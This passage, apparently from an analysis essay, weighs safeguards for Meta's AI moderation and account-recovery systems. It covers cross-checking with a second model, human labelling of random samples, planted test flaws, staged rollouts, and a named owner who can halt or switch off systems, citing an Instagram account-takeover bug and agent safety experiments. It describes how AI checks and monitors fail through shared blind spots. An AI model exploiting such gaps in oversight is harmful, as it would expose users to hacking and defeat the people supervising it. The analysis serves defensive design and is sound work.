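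The drawback is a less accurate second opinion. If a leading model is right 92% of the time and a small one 66%, they will disagree on about a third of cases, far too many for people to review. Ordinary posts are easier to judge than the pairs in that test, so the models would disagree less often in practice, but a platform would still have to limit this method to severe or high-impact cases. It would also have to maintain and test two models. Using one model for both moderation and support, as Meta does, avoids that work but makes shared mistakes more likely.

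Having people label a random sample keeps up the supply of new human labels, and can expose blind spots that the checks share if the sample includes cases that every check passed. At the $0.50 a review assumed earlier, 1,000 labels a day would cost about $180,000 a year. Doing this separately in 50 languages would cost about $9 million, and expert labels would cost several times more. The Financial Times reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year by using more AI, which is still far more than this labeling would cost.

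Planted test cases take less work because the company already knows the answers. It could send 100 known flaws through the whole chain and count how many get past every check. If the three checks in the example were independent, the chance of 11 or more getting through would be well under one in 1,000, so that result would be a clear warning. For account recovery, a tester could use the finished product, with every part connected, to try to reset the password of a test account that belongs to somebody else. This kind of test might have exposed the Instagram flaw.

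Planted cases are limited by what their writers think to test. If the same people also wrote the rules, they may overlook the same risks in both. Former moderators, outside researchers and people who speak the relevant languages would probably suggest different cases. The company also has to do engineering work to keep harmful test posts from reaching real users.

A staged rollout limits the damage from a flaw that the tests missed. The company gives a new system to a small group of users and watches what happens before giving it to more. Meta says it is introducing AI enforcement in phases, with testing at each step. But a flaw that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial with 10,000 users. Hackers may also wait until a tool is widely available before they openly use a flaw. A slow rollout also delays the benefits, including for people locked out of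 their accounts.

Automating one check at a time is safer than replacing risk review, moderation and appeals together. If people keep doing the other checks for a few months, they can find what the new system misses. The company has to pay for both the people and the new system during the changeover, and it waits longer for the savings.

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole chain. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, neither telling every agent to take responsibility for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. The lead used the same model as the other agents, so it presumably had the same blind spots. It helped because it was assigned to look for problems and had the power to act on what it found. Someone in this role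 can prevent problems that everyone leaves to someone else, but is less likely to find a flaw that no one can recognize.

On a platform, the owner should be a named person who can see results from risk review, moderation, support and appeals. Zuckerberg already has to certify that Meta complies with the FTC's privacy order, but a chief executive cannot follow every product closely. A more junior owner would have more time but less power. Other teams might become less careful if they assumed the owner would catch their mistakes, so the company would need to keep their duties clear. Greater safety also raised costs in the sepsis experiment, because software that caught more cases led to more patients being treated.

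An owner who can't stop a launch can only give advice. Suppose a week of more testing costs $1 million and could catch a serious flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A delay is then worthwhile if the chance of catching such a flaw is above 2%. At that threshold, the tests will find nothing serious in 49 out of 50 delays, and product teams will complain about nearly all of them. The owner therefore needs protection from managers who judge performance by how quickly teams launch.

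The same person should be able to turn off a system that is already running. After the takeovers, Meta paused an experimental chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords but left all its other products on, according to internal documents Isaac and Tan saw. That may have been reasonable if the bug affected only one route into accounts. But this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that the company was still checking its other chatbots for similar problems. Turning off those chatbots until the checks were complete would have left some users without help, but keeping them on exposed others to any similar flaw Meta had not yet found.
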